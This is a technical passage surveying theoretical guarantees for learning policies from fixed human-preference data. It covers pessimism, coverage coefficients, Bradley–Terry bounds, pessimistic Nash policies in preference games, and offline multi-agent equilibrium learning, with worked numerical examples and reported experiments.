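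This is Zhu and colleagues' main bound, apart from constants. Their theorem uses a factor, κ, to convert errors in predicted preference into errors in reward. They compute κ for reward differences up to half the possible range, but the proof requires the full range. If differences can reach 10, using the full range raises κ from about 150 to about 22,000.

The square root measures coverage. Suppose the responses in every compared pair differ by one unit in length, and those in 1% of pairs also differ by one unit in politeness, with no correlation between the two differences. The square root is then 1 for a target that is one unit longer than the baseline, and 10 for a target that is one unit more polite. An equally tight bound for the polite target therefore requires 100 times as many comparisons. If the compared responses never differ in politeness, Σ has no inverse. Zhu and colleagues then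 add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, and the bound for the polite target no longer shrinks with n.

They also prove that no method can do much better. Among problems in which the coverage factor for the best policy is at most Λ, every method loses at least a constant times Λ · √(d/n) on some problem, provided there are more than six features and n is large enough. The pessimistic rule's upper bound has the same dependence on Λ, d and n, but it also contains κ, which the lower bound does not. The result supports pessimism when the data cover the best policy, and gives little information about other cases.

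The linear analysis does not extend well to neural networks. When Zhu and colleagues allow the reward to be a nonlinear function of its parameters, their error bound gains a term that stays constant as n grows. Zhan and colleagues' likelihood version space avoids this term if the model class contains the true model and keeps rewards within a fixed range.

Their coverage coefficient considers each reward model r that underrates the target relative to the baseline:

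C is the largest value, over such r, of the square of the average amount by which r underrates T, divided by the average squared error of r's reward differences on the compared pairs.

Zhan and colleagues work with the square root of this quantity. Only models that underrate the target matter, because the estimation error V(T) − lower(T) involves no others. C is zero if the target is the baseline. If the baseline produced one side of the pairs, C is at most the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the policy that produced the other side.

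For a finite class and a slack of ζ = log(|R|/δ), the error in predicted preference on the data is at most √(3 · log(|R|/δ)/n), as before. Multiplying by κ turns this into an error in reward differences, and multiplying by √C carries it over to the target. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

V(T) − V(π̂) ≤ κ · √(3 · C · log(|R|/δ)/n).

Zhan and colleagues' theorem has the same form, but it replaces |R| with a bracketing number and 3 with an unspecified constant. Halving the bound requires four times as many comparisons, as does keeping the bound the same when C increases fourfold.

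The bound can be loose even with many comparisons. With a thousand candidate models, 10,000 comparisons, δ = 0.05 and reward differences of at most 1, the bound is 0.28 if C = 1. At C ≈ 13 it reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out. If reward differences can reach 5, then κ is about 150, and reducing the bound to 0.5 takes about 2.7 million comparisons even with C = 1. The theorem is more useful for identifying which policies the data must cover than for predicting the loss on a particular dataset.

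### Responses that consist of many steps

Zhan and colleagues' theorem also applies to trajectories, sequences of states and actions that annotators compare as wholes. A language model's response is one example, since the model writes it one token at a time. Covering the target can be much harder with trajectories because small differences at each step multiply. If the target is 1.1 times as likely as the data-collecting policy to choose each of 100 tokens in a response, it is almost 14,000 times as likely to produce the whole response.

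Jiang and Xie explain that estimates which reweight whole trajectories need exponentially more data as the number of steps grows. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning can avoid this by using methods based on value functions, which need only data that cover the individual states and actions the target policy visits. But these methods rely on a recorded reward for every step, which comparisons of whole responses do not provide.

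Zhan and colleagues prove that step-by-step coverage is insufficient for such comparisons. In their construction, restated for text, an answer has two sentences, each either plain or technical, and every answer in the dataset has one of each. One reward function gives a point for each plain sentence and nothing for technical ones, and the other does the reverse.

Every answer in the dataset earns exactly 1 point under both functions, so annotators who follow either one label the pairs at random. The best answer earns 2 points, and it is all plain under one function and all technical under the other. Any policy's expected scores under the two functions add up to 2, so the learner scores at least 1 point below the best answer under one of them, however many comparisons it has. This happens even though each kind of sentence can appear in each position half the time, so the data cover every individual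 step well.

A further lower bound shows that the loss must grow with the largest ratio of a whole trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability under the data distribution. For large n, this bound depends on the ratio and on n in nearly the same way as the upper bound. These are worst cases over all reward functions, and C can be far smaller for a class that links the rewards of different trajectories.

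When annotators compare single actions instead, Zhan and colleagues use no pessimism. They assume that an annotator judges an action by the total reward that would follow if every later action were optimal. The learner fits this quantity by maximum likelihood and takes the best action in each state. The guarantee requires that the data cover the states the best policy visits, including every alternative action there, and that near-ties between the best action and its rivals be rare. One benefit is a smaller κ, because a single action usually changes the total reward by much less than the difference between two whole trajectories. Zhu and colleagues had considered the same setting and left open how to make a pessimistic rule work when coverage is poor. They had difficulty because such comparisons reflect the value of actions under optimal play, while a pessimistic estimate of an arbitrary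 policy's value requires the value of actions under that policy.

### Unknown transitions

So far we have assumed that the learner knows which state each action leads to. This is true when a model writes a single response, since the next state is the text so far plus the new token. The assumption fails for a robot, or in a conversation, where the next state depends on the user's reply.

Zhan and colleagues handle such cases by adding a version space of transition models. The learner fits the transition probabilities at each step to the recorded trajectories by maximum likelihood and keeps all models whose likelihood is close enough to the best. It then chooses the policy whose value is highest under the worst combination of reward and transition models. The three-term proof still applies, with the worst combination replacing the worst reward.

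The bound gains a second error term, proportional to

H · r_max · √(C_P² · log(H · N_P/δ)/n).

H is the number of steps and r_max is the largest possible reward for a trajectory. N_P is the bracketing number of the largest class of transition models. C_P measures how much larger the errors of transition models can be on the states and actions that the target visits than on the data. Coverage of individual steps is enough for this term because the dataset records every transition separately, but the reward still needs coverage of whole trajectories.

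The guarantee of doing at least as well as the baseline becomes weaker because, when the target is the baseline, the reward error is zero but the transition error remains. The theorem therefore allows the chosen policy to be worse than the baseline by up to the transition error.

### Good responses that the data barely contain

The main objection to the max-min rule is that it can reject excellent responses because annotators rarely saw them. If D's true reward is 1 point higher than A's but D appears in only one comparison, the pessimistic learner stays with A even if D wins that comparison. More comparisons between A and B don't help, because when the class allows any rewards for the three responses, C for the policy that always gives D equals n, which cancels the n in the denominator of the bound.

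The standard reply is that no rule can reliably find such responses, because the data do not distinguish them from bad ones. In the extreme case, Zhan and colleagues' two-sentence example, two reward functions with opposite ideal answers produce the same distribution of labels. Steier's (2025) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, makes the general point that reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the coverage coefficient is infinite.

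The reply is weaker when the data contain a little information. Suppose D is either 1 point better or 1 point worse than A, and the learner sees a single comparison between them. A learner that follows the label is wrong 27% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.27 in both cases. The pessimistic learner loses nothing if D is worse and 1 point if D is better. Following the label therefore has the smaller worst-case expected loss in this example.

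The balance changes when there are many rare responses, because some bad ones win by luck. Suppose one of a thousand rare responses is 1 point better than A, the rest are 1 point worse, and each is compared with A once. About 270 will win, and picking one of these winners at random finds the good response less than 0.3% of the time. The pessimistic learner keeps A and misses the good response, but so would almost any other learner. Language models are closer to this case, because a prompt has a vast number of possible responses.

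The objection also rests partly on mistaking rare responses for poorly covered ones. If D is just a more concise version of A, and annotators have compared many other pairs that differ in conciseness, a reward class with a shared weight for conciseness can give D a high worst-case value even if D never appears in the data. Whether the max-min rule rejects a good new response therefore depends on how the reward models generalize. If the class generalizes wrongly, it may exclude the true reward, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

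## Computing a pessimistic Nash policy against every opponent

A learner that assumes no reward function must account for both the opponent and the preference function, because the result of a match depends on both. The pessimistic Nash policy is the policy that does best against the worst combination of an opponent and a preference function from the version space. With enough comparisons, it does nearly as well as the true Nash policy, provided the data cover the Nash policy against every opponent. It is much harder to compute than an ordinary Nash policy, because pessimism removes the symmetry that makes preference games easy to solve.

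### Offline games with observed payoffs

The same kind of caution works in games where the data record payoffs instead of preferences. In *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) study zero-sum games that last H steps. At each step both players choose an action, the first player collects a payoff at the second player's expense, and the game moves to a new state. The dataset contains n recorded plays. Average payoffs and transition probabilities are linear in d known features φ of the state and the two actions.

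The method works backwards from the last step. At each step it does the following:

1. It fits the current payoff plus the value of the next state by least squares, once using a low estimate of the next state's value and once using a high one.
2. It subtracts a penalty from the low fit and adds the same penalty to the high fit. The penalty is a multiple ρ of √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the data for that step, so it is large for combinations of actions unlike those in the data.
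3. It solves two ordinary matrix games, one with the low payoffs and one with the high payoffs. The first player keeps its equilibrium strategy from the low game. The second player, who wants payoffs to be small, keeps its strategy from the high game.

Least squares and linear programming do all the work, so the method is fast when each player has few actions.

Zhong and colleagues prove that the resulting Nash gap is at most 4ρ times the relative uncertainty, which is the largest expected sum of √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ) over the course of a game when one player follows the equilibrium and the other can use any policy. For example, suppose a one-step game has three actions per player, a separate feature for each pair of actions, and an equilibrium in which each player always takes one action. Five of the nine pairs include an equilibrium action, and if the rarest of these five appears m times in the data,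 the relative uncertainty is 1/√(1 + m). The other four pairs do not affect the bound. No method can do much better in general, because for every method there is a game and a dataset on which the expected gap is at least a constant times the relative uncertainty.

A dataset that covers only the equilibrium is not enough to learn it. Zhong and colleagues construct two games with three actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1. In one game the equilibrium is for both players to take their second action, and in the other it is for both to take their third. Both action pairs have a payoff of 0 in both games, and the dataset contains only these two pairs. It therefore covers the equilibrium of either game, but the learner cannot use it to tell the games apart. For any strategies the learner picks, the Nash gaps in the two games add up to at least 2, so the gap is at least 1 in one of them.

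Preference games make this problem worse. If the Nash policy always gives A, data that cover only the equilibrium compare A with itself. Each label is then equally likely to favor either copy, whatever annotators think of A.

### A double minimum

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* formulates the preference game with a given preference model (*Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023), which leaves the question of how to find the equilibrium. Ye and colleagues ask what a learner can achieve when it has to estimate the preference function from n labels. Their offline algorithm has three steps:

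1. Fit P̂ by maximum likelihood and build the squared-distance version space of radius β²/2 around it.
2. Give each policy π the conservative value

   lower(π) = min over opponents π′, and over P in the version space, of J_P(π, π′),

   where J_P is the value of the match, including both KL penalties, when P is the preference function.
3. Choose the policy π̂ with the highest lower(π).

The two minima can be taken in either order, so they are equivalent to a single adversary who picks the opponent and the preference function together. A policy's lower value is at most 1/2, because the adversary can pick the same policy as the opponent, and a policy playing itself gets 1/2 under every preference function.

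To see how this changes the learner's choice, switch off the KL penalty and suppose that there are three responses. The fitted function gives A a 70% chance of beating B, and gives C a 55% chance of beating either of the others. The version space allows A's chance against B to lie anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, C's chance against A from 0.5 to 0.6, and C's chance against B, a pair that annotators rarely compared, from 0.2 to 0.9. For simplicity, let the three chances vary independently. The lowest plausible chance that the response in the row beats the one in the column is then:

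| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The Nash policy of the fitted function always gives C, since C beats both A and B. Its lower value is only 0.2, because B might beat C 80% of the time. Always giving A is safer because its lower value is 0.4. The pessimistic Nash policy raises this to 0.44 by giving A 60% of the time, to guard against B, and C 40% of the time, to guard against C. It wins at least 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44 of its matches against B, at least 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44 against C, and at least half against A.

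### The guarantee

Ye and colleagues assume that the class is finite and contains the true preference function. They set β² = 2 · log(|P|/δ), where |P| is the number of functions in the class, and prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

1/2 − (min over π′ of J(π̂, π′)) ≤ 4β · √(C/n).

The left-hand side is how far π̂'s value against a best-responding opponent falls below the equilibrium value, under the true preferences. If both players use π̂, the Nash gap is twice this shortfall.

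Write π\* for the Nash policy. C is then the largest value of the coverage coefficient C(π\*, π′) over all opponents π′.

The bound depends only on how well the data cover matches that involve the Nash policy. The data can be uninformative about how two other policies would do against each other, much as poor coverage of other policies did no harm when a reward existed. But the maximum runs over every opponent, so the data must cover the Nash policy against all of them. This condition, called unilateral coverage, is far stronger than covering one target policy. However, the bound has no factor κ, because success in a preference game is already measured in predicted preferences. The Bradley–Terry bound needed κ to convert errors in predicted preference into errors in reward.

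The proof splits the shortfall into a sum of five terms. Zhang and colleagues set out the same decomposition before giving an analysis that avoids pessimism. Let J_low(π, π′) be the smallest J_P(π, π′) over the version space. Let w\* and ŵ be the worst opponents for π\* and π̂, respectively, according to J_low, and let π† be the true best response to π̂. The left-hand column lists the five terms.

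| Term | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| J(π\*, π\*) − J(π\*, w\*) | Not positive: at an equilibrium, no opponent can push the value below 1/2 | 0 |
| J(π\*, w\*) − J_low(π\*, w\*) | Can be positive: the estimation error for the Nash policy | 0.089 |
| J_low(π\*, w\*) − J_low(π̂, ŵ) | Not positive: this is lower(π\*) − lower(π̂), and π̂ has the highest lower value | −0.029 |
| J_low(π̂, ŵ) − J_low(π̂, π†) | Not positive: ŵ is the worst opponent for π̂ under J_low | 0 |
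| J_low(π̂, π†) − J(π̂, π†) | Not positive: the version space contains the true function | −0.030 |

The last column continues the three-response example under the assumption that A's true win rate is 70% against B, while C's is 55% against A but only 30% against B. These preferences form a cycle, and the true Nash policy gives A and C four times in nine each and B once in nine. The best response to the pessimistic policy is to always give C, against which the pessimistic policy wins only 47% of the time. Its shortfall is 0.03, the sum of the column. The fitted function's Nash policy loses to B 70% of the time, so its shortfall is 0.20.

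Only the second term remains to be bounded. The KL penalties cancel in it, leaving the difference between the true function and the worst function in the version space, averaged over a match between π\* and w\*. Both functions are close to P̂ on the data, and on new pairs from the same distribution, each has a mean squared difference from P̂ of at most 2β²/n. Each function's prediction for the match is therefore within β · √(2C/n) of P̂'s. Adding the two errors gives 2√2 · β · √(C/n), which Ye and colleagues state with 4 in place of 2√2 ≈ 2.8.

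Correcting the missing factor of ½ in the paper's proof widens the version space and raises the constant to 2√3 ≈ 3.5. The theorem's bound still holds because it rounds the constant up to 4.

### How many comparisons the bound requires

To guarantee a shortfall of at most ε, the theorem needs

n = 32 · log(|P|/δ) · C/ε².

For a thousand candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, n is about 32,000 comparisons if C = 1 and 3.2 million if C = 100. A Nash gap of 0.1 requires a shortfall of 0.05, which takes four times as many comparisons. The size of the class affects n much less than coverage does. With a million candidates and C = 1, n rises only to 54,000.

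Without the KL penalty, no policy can fall short by more than 1/2, so a bound above 1/2 is useless. With 10,000 comparisons and a thousand candidates, the bound is useful only if C is below 8. Zhang and colleagues note that such arguments give an error that shrinks only like 1/√n, and they obtain a faster rate without pessimism by making more use of the KL penalty.

The penalty also limits how far the relevant opponent can move from the reference policy. In the proof, the data need to cover the Nash policy only against w\*, which is a best response under some function in the version space. Win chances lie between 0 and 1, so a penalised best response can multiply the reference policy's probability for any response by at most e^η. The same limit applies to the Nash policy, so if the reference policy generated both responses in every compared pair, the coverage coefficient for the Nash policy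 against w\* is at most e^(2η).

For η = 1 the limit is 7.4, and about 230,000 comparisons guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. For η = 5 the limit is about 22,000, and the same guarantee takes about 700 million comparisons. A strong penalty thus provides coverage automatically, but it keeps both players near the reference policy. The limit no longer holds if a model other than the reference policy wrote the responses, and Ye and colleagues expect C to be enormous for language models in practice.

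They also prove a refined bound in which any other opponent π′ can replace w\*. This bound uses the coverage coefficient for π\* against π′ and adds the term J_low(π\*, π′) − lower(π\*), which is how much higher the pessimistic value of π\* is against π′ than against w\*. The refined bound helps if, for some well-covered opponent, that difference is small.

It doesn't help much when the opponent can freely use a response that the data contain nothing about. Such a response might beat the Nash policy every time, so lower(π\*) can be close to 0. In that case the extra term is about 1/2, because well-covered opponents hold the Nash policy to a win rate of about 1/2. Poor coverage can also distort the choice of policy, as Gupta and colleagues show with three responses, one of which never appears in the data.

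### Subtracting a penalty from each comparison

The second version of Ye and colleagues' algorithm subtracts their pointwise penalty from P̂ for each prompt and pair of responses. The result is an ordinary zero-sum game with fixed payoffs, much like one step of Zhong and colleagues' method. In the three-response example, the three chances vary independently, so the table of lowest chances is already such a game, and both versions choose the same policy.

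The guarantee becomes

shortfall ≤ 4β · √(C′/n) − (1/η) · average of KL(π\* ‖ π̂).

C′ is never smaller than C, because it takes the worst candidate separately for each prompt and only then averages over prompts. In return, the bound contains a negative term. It comes from a property of KL-regularized maximization: when π̂ is the best policy against a fixed opponent, any other policy π does worse by exactly (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π̂). The shortfall can't be negative, so moving the KL term to the other side gives

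average of KL(π\* ‖ π̂) ≤ 4ηβ · √(C′/n).

The learner's policy is therefore close to the Nash policy, as well as getting a similar result. This is useful when the penalty is strong, but the upper bound on the distance between the two policies grows in proportion to η.

The extra term depends on the game having a saddle point, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. A game with fixed pointwise penalties has one, but the version-space game may not. In the example, the learner can guarantee 0.44 if it moves first and the adversary then picks the opponent and the preference function. If the adversary had to commit to both first, the learner could always get at least 1/2, because each preference function has a Nash policy that guarantees it. The five-term proof doesn't need a saddle point because it only uses the fact that π̂ has the highest lower value.

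### Why self-play no longer works

With one known preference function, both players have the same Nash policy, so an algorithm can search for the equilibrium using a single policy that plays against itself.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) turns this into a short calculation. The Nash policy satisfies

π(a|x) is proportional to π₀(a|x) · exp(η · P(x, a, π)),

where P(x, a, π) is the chance that a beats a response drawn from π. One can start from any policy, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the new policy and repeat. In the paper's experiments this process converged to the Nash policy.

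Many practical methods use the same shortcut. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the structure of the game to replace adversarial training of two players with an algorithm that trains only one. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) also searches for one policy that serves both sides. For language models, this avoids the need for a second network with billions of parameters.

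Gupta and colleagues point out that pessimism breaks the symmetry between the learner and the opponent, because it resolves all uncertainty in the opponent's favor. Under any real preference function, the chance that A beats C and the chance that C beats A add up to 1. In the table of lowest chances, they add up to 0.9, and the total for B and C is 0.3. At the equilibrium of that table, the learner gives A 60% of the time and C 40%, while the opponent gives B 20% of the time and C 80%.

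Running self-play on the table anyway can lead to a bad policy. Against an opponent that always gives C, the learner's lowest chances of winning are 0.4 with A, 0.1 with B and 0.5 with C, so C is a best response to itself. Self-play can therefore settle on always giving C, even though this policy has a lower value of just 0.2 because B might beat C 80% of the time. Self-play doesn't switch to B because the table uses B's lowest chance of winning when the learner gives it, and its highest only when the opponent does.

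Some other kinds of caution keep the symmetry. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) let each player judge a response by a risk measure instead of its average chance of winning. The measure can give extra weight to the opponent's responses that beat that response most often. Both players apply the same measure to their own results, and Horwitz and colleagues prove that the players still share one equilibrium policy, which self-play can find. This guards against uneven results under a given preference function, but not against errors in estimating that function. Giving each player the same doubts about the preference function would also restore symmetry, but it would lose the worst-case guarantee, as the failure of self-play in the example shows.

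The version-space problem is hard even for a fixed policy π. Eliminating the opponent is easy, because its best response has the same exponential form as before. For each prompt, apart from the penalty on π, the remaining value is

−(1/η) · log(average over b from π₀ of exp(−η · P(x, π, b))),

where P(x, π, b) is the chance that a response drawn from π beats b. The adversary then has to minimize this over P. The expression is concave in P, so it can have many separate local minima, and following the slope downhill may end at a preference function that is far from the worst. The learner would then overestimate the policy's lower value. The corresponding step for rewards is much simpler, because a policy's average reward is linear in the reward function.

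### What Ye and colleagues tested

Ye and colleagues' experiments compare three procedures but do not include the pessimistic algorithm. All three start from the same 7-billion-parameter language model. DPO and IPO learn from a fixed dataset. IPO resembles DPO but does not assume a Bradley–Terry reward, and Ye and colleagues interpret it as finding a best response to the fixed reference policy. The third procedure is an online version of IPO that collects new comparisons over three rounds. For the fixed dataset, the starting model generated two responses to each of 60,000 prompts, and Ye and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter preference model instead of people to label them.

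The same preference model judged the methods on 3,000 held-out prompts. Offline IPO beat the starting model 88% of the time and DPO 59%, while the online version beat offline IPO 78% of the time. None of these methods builds a version space or searches for a worst preference function, so the results are evidence for IPO and for collecting new data, but not for pessimism.

The offline runs also show little need for extra caution in this setting. Ye and colleagues trained IPO with three strengths of KL penalty, and the weakest gave the best policy. It beat the policy trained with a penalty five times as strong 67% of the time, and the one trained with a penalty ten times as strong 77% of the time. It also did best on a separate set of prompts judged by GPT-4. If overoptimization had been severe, the weakest penalty should have done worst. But three settings are too few to find where quality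 starts to fall, and a weaker penalty might have revealed it.

Gupta and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody had tested the unrestricted pessimistic Nash policy empirically, which they attributed to the difficulty of the optimization.

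## Using upper and lower values together to bound the Nash gap

In a preference game, one player's win is the other's loss. Players' interests overlap more in other settings, such as self-driving cars at a junction or several language-model agents working on one project. Each of the m players then has its own reward, and player i's value V_i(π) depends on all the players' policies, written as the joint policy π = (π₁, …, π_m). The learner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. To find one from fixed data, the learner needs a low estimate of each player's value under a joint policy and a high estimate of the value that player could get by deviating from it.

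With m players, the Nash gap is

Nash gap(π) = sum over players i of [max over π′ᵢ of V_i(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − V_i(π)],

where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except player i. The learner doesn't know the true values, so it minimizes an estimate instead:

estimated gap(π) = sum over players i of [max over π′ᵢ of upper_i(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − lower_i(π)].

If each player's version space contains that player's true reward, the true values lie between the lower and upper values. The estimated gap is then at least as large as the Nash gap for every joint policy, including policies that the data cover poorly. The learner can report the estimated gap of its final policy as an upper bound on that policy's Nash gap. This bound holds whenever the version spaces contain the true rewards, which happens with high probability.

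### A deviation that the data barely contain

Suppose two players each choose A or B in a symmetric game. The table gives a player's reward for each combination of choices, with the range the data allow.

| Own action | Other's action | True reward | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| A | B | 1 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| B | A | 5 | 0 to 6 |
| B | B | 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose B. If both choose A, each can gain 2 by switching, so the Nash gap is 4.

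A learner that uses lower values throughout would miss this. It values a switch from A to B at 0, below the 2.9 it assigns to staying, and concludes that neither player would gain by leaving A. Low estimates guard against overrating a policy, but when applied to deviations they make the current policy look more stable than it is. Using upper values throughout can also fail, because overrating the current policy makes deviations look unattractive.

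The estimated gain from deviating is the upper value of the deviation minus the lower value of the current policy. If both players choose A, the estimated gain from switching is 6 − 2.9 = 3.1 per player, or 6.2 in total. If both choose B, the action with the highest upper value is also B, and the estimated gain is 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4 per player, or 0.8 in total. No other joint policy has a lower total estimate, even if the players randomize, so the learner correctly chooses B for both.

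The figure of 0.8 is larger than necessary because it uses values of 2.2 in one term and 1.8 in the other for the same joint action, although no single reward model assigns both values. If the learner evaluates both terms under the same model and then takes the largest gap across models, the estimated gap for B is 0, because switching to A earns at most 1.4 and staying earns at least 1.8. The estimate for A remains 6.2.

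### What the guarantee depends on

The proof compares the chosen policy π̂ with a true equilibrium π\*. The Nash gap of π̂ is at most its estimated gap, which is at most the estimated gap of π\* because π̂ minimizes the estimated gap. No player can gain by deviating from π\*, so its estimated gap can come only from estimation errors. For each player, these are the amount by which the upper value overestimates the deviation with the highest upper value and the amount by which the lower value underestimates the value of π\*. Both errors are small under unilateral coverage.

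Two-player zero-sum games are easier because V₂ = −V₁, so the values of the current policy cancel in the Nash gap. The gap is then player 1's best value against π₂ minus its worst value when it plays π₁. The first term depends only on π₂, so player 1 can ignore it and choose π₁ to maximize its lower value against the worst-case opponent, as the pessimistic Nash policy does. With more players, or with partly shared interests, the terms don't separate this way because each player's incentive to deviate depends on what everyone else does. The learner therefore has to judge whole joint policies.

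### Intervals for whole strategies

*Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022) developed this approach for games with finitely many states and actions. The method is called strategy-wise bonus and surrogate minimization. The surrogate is the estimated gap, which the method minimizes in place of the true gap. The bonus is the margin of error, applied to a whole joint strategy instead of to each joint action.

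The number of joint actions multiplies with each extra player, so five players with four actions each have 1,024. Suppose each joint action appears ten times in the data, with noise of standard deviation 1. The estimated average reward of one joint action then has a standard error of 0.32. If every player picks at random, the strategy's value is the average over all 1,024 joint actions, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.01. The learner must widen the confidence intervals for strategy values so that they all hold at once, but only modestly, because five players acting independently have 15 free probabilities per state.

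As Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) report in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, Cui and Du's error is of order

√(H⁴ · S² · log N · C/n)

for a game with H steps and S states, where N is roughly the number of joint policies under consideration, n is the number of samples and C is the unilateral coverage coefficient.

Zhang, Bai and Jiang extend the method to games with too many states to list. Their algorithm, Bellman-consistent equilibrium learning, uses Xie and colleagues' construction to build a version space of value functions for each player and each joint policy, including every deviation. Within each space, the highest and lowest predictions for the initial state are the upper and lower values. The algorithm then minimizes the estimated gap, defined here as the largest gain available to any one player rather than the sum of all players' gains.

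Their analysis also shows that full unilateral coverage can be more than the learner needs. Write width(π) for the upper value of a joint policy minus its lower value. If the model classes contain the true value functions, the gap of the learned policy is at most the following amount for the player for whom it is largest:

min over deviations π̃ᵢ of [width(π\*) + width(π̃ᵢ, π\*₋ᵢ) + shortfall(π̃ᵢ)].

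The shortfall is how far the upper value of π̃ᵢ lies below the highest upper value of any deviation. One can always make it zero by choosing the deviation with the highest upper value as π̃ᵢ. The data therefore have to cover the equilibrium and that deviation well, but they can cover other deviations less well if those are already clearly worse.

A small game shows how much this can save. The row player wants the payoff to be high and the column player wants it to be low. (Zhang, Bai and Jiang's text swaps these roles, but the stated equilibrium requires them this way round.)

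| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a₂ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁), and a player who deviates from it loses 0.25. Suppose the equilibrium pair makes up half of the data and each of the four deviations a thousandth. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee based on unilateral coverage requires about 10 million samples to reach a gap of 0.01, because it depends on estimating every deviation accurately. The refined guarantee requires about 20,000, because a rough estimate is enough to detect a loss of 0.25, and after that only the error in estimating the equilibrium pair matters.

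### Learning every player's reward from comparisons

Both of these methods use datasets that record each player's rewards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, learn the rewards from comparisons instead. For every pair of trajectories, each player has a separate label for the one it prefers, and the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model of that player's total reward. Rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The method has five steps:

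1. Fit each player's reward weights by maximum likelihood and draw a confidence ellipsoid around them, as Zhu and colleagues do for one learner.
2. For every state and joint action, find the highest and lowest reward that any weights in the ellipsoid give.
3. Compute the lower value of a joint policy by working backwards from the last step, as Zhong and colleagues do, with the low rewards and a penalty for thin data. At each step, average over the players' actions.
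4. Compute the upper value of a player's best deviation in the same way, but with high rewards and an added bonus. At each state, let that player take its best action while the others follow their policies.
5. Choose the joint policy with the smallest sum of upper minus lower values.

The Nash gap of the result is at most four times the largest value, over all deviations from the equilibrium by one player, of

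expected sum over steps of [C_P · transition uncertainty + C_r · reward uncertainty].

The multipliers C_P and C_r grow like dH and √(dH), up to logarithmic factors. The uncertainties are large for features that rarely appear in the data, so the bound depends on unilateral coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also show that covering the equilibrium alone is not enough when the data are comparisons, which extends an earlier result. Their proof of the bound sums errors over the players, so the bound should have an extra factor of m, which the theorem omits.

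A more serious weakness is that the theorem measures uncertainty about the absolute reward of each joint action, whereas comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant. In a one-step game with four joint actions, each with its own feature, even unlimited comparisons can only halve the learner's initial reward uncertainty, so the stated bound never reaches zero. The constant cancels from the true Nash gap, but it remains in the bound because the theorem treats upper and lower rewards separately. Measuring rewards relative to a fixed baseline would probably fix this, as would evaluating both terms of the gap under the same reward model.

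### Experiments on cooperative tasks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe their theoretical algorithm as computationally inefficient, and their experiments use a simpler pipeline. One neural network learns a reward for each step from simulated preferences, and another learns to imitate the data. The agents then maximize the learned reward plus the weighted log-probability of their actions under the imitation network. This discourages actions that are rare in the data, but the pipeline computes no upper values and doesn't estimate a Nash gap.

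Three of the tasks are particle environments, in which simple agents move around a plane. In Spread, they have to occupy separate landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents knows only the other's target and has to communicate it. In Tag, several predators chase a prey that follows a fixed policy. In the fourth, Overcooked, two cooks prepare and serve dishes. The agents under training are teammates in all four tasks, and the scores are team returns. The results therefore show which data lead to good teamwork, but they are only indirect evidence about equilibria in games where agents' interests conflict.

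The datasets contain 38,400 trajectories for each particle environment and 960 for Overcooked. Each has ten times as many compared pairs as trajectories. They mix four kinds of play: all experts, all experts except one less skilled agent, all less skilled agents, and random actions. The second kind is the unilateral data the theory requires. The table gives the mix in that order and the average return (higher is better).

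| Dataset | Mix | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.16 | −18.89 | 238.89 ± 3.50 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.03 | −18.80 | 221.80 ± 26.66 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −20.98 | −18.80 | 35.26 ± 55.19 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.01 | −28.97 | 3.36 ± 7.19 |

Unilateral data clearly helped only in Overcooked, where replacing it with expert play lowered the score from 222 to 35. A second learning algorithm gave a similar drop, from 215 to 50, though scores varied widely between runs. In Reference, unilateral data brought no gain beyond that from adding random play to expert play. The data mix made no difference in Spread. In Tag, which demands precise movement, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

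Besides missing deviations, uninformative labels could also explain why pure expert data did so badly in Reference. If all trajectories are about equally good, the labels contain little information about what makes one better. The learned rewards had a mean squared error of 2.33 against the true rewards, with both scaled to variance 1. Unrelated quantities would give an error of 2, so the reward model had learned nothing useful. The other three datasets gave errors between 1.09 and 1.19. Overcooked doesn't fit this explanation, because pure expert data gave the smallest reward error there (1.72) but the worst policy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that a model can reward cooking a dish instead of serving it and still rank whole trajectories well, which makes the error at individual steps a poor guide in that game.

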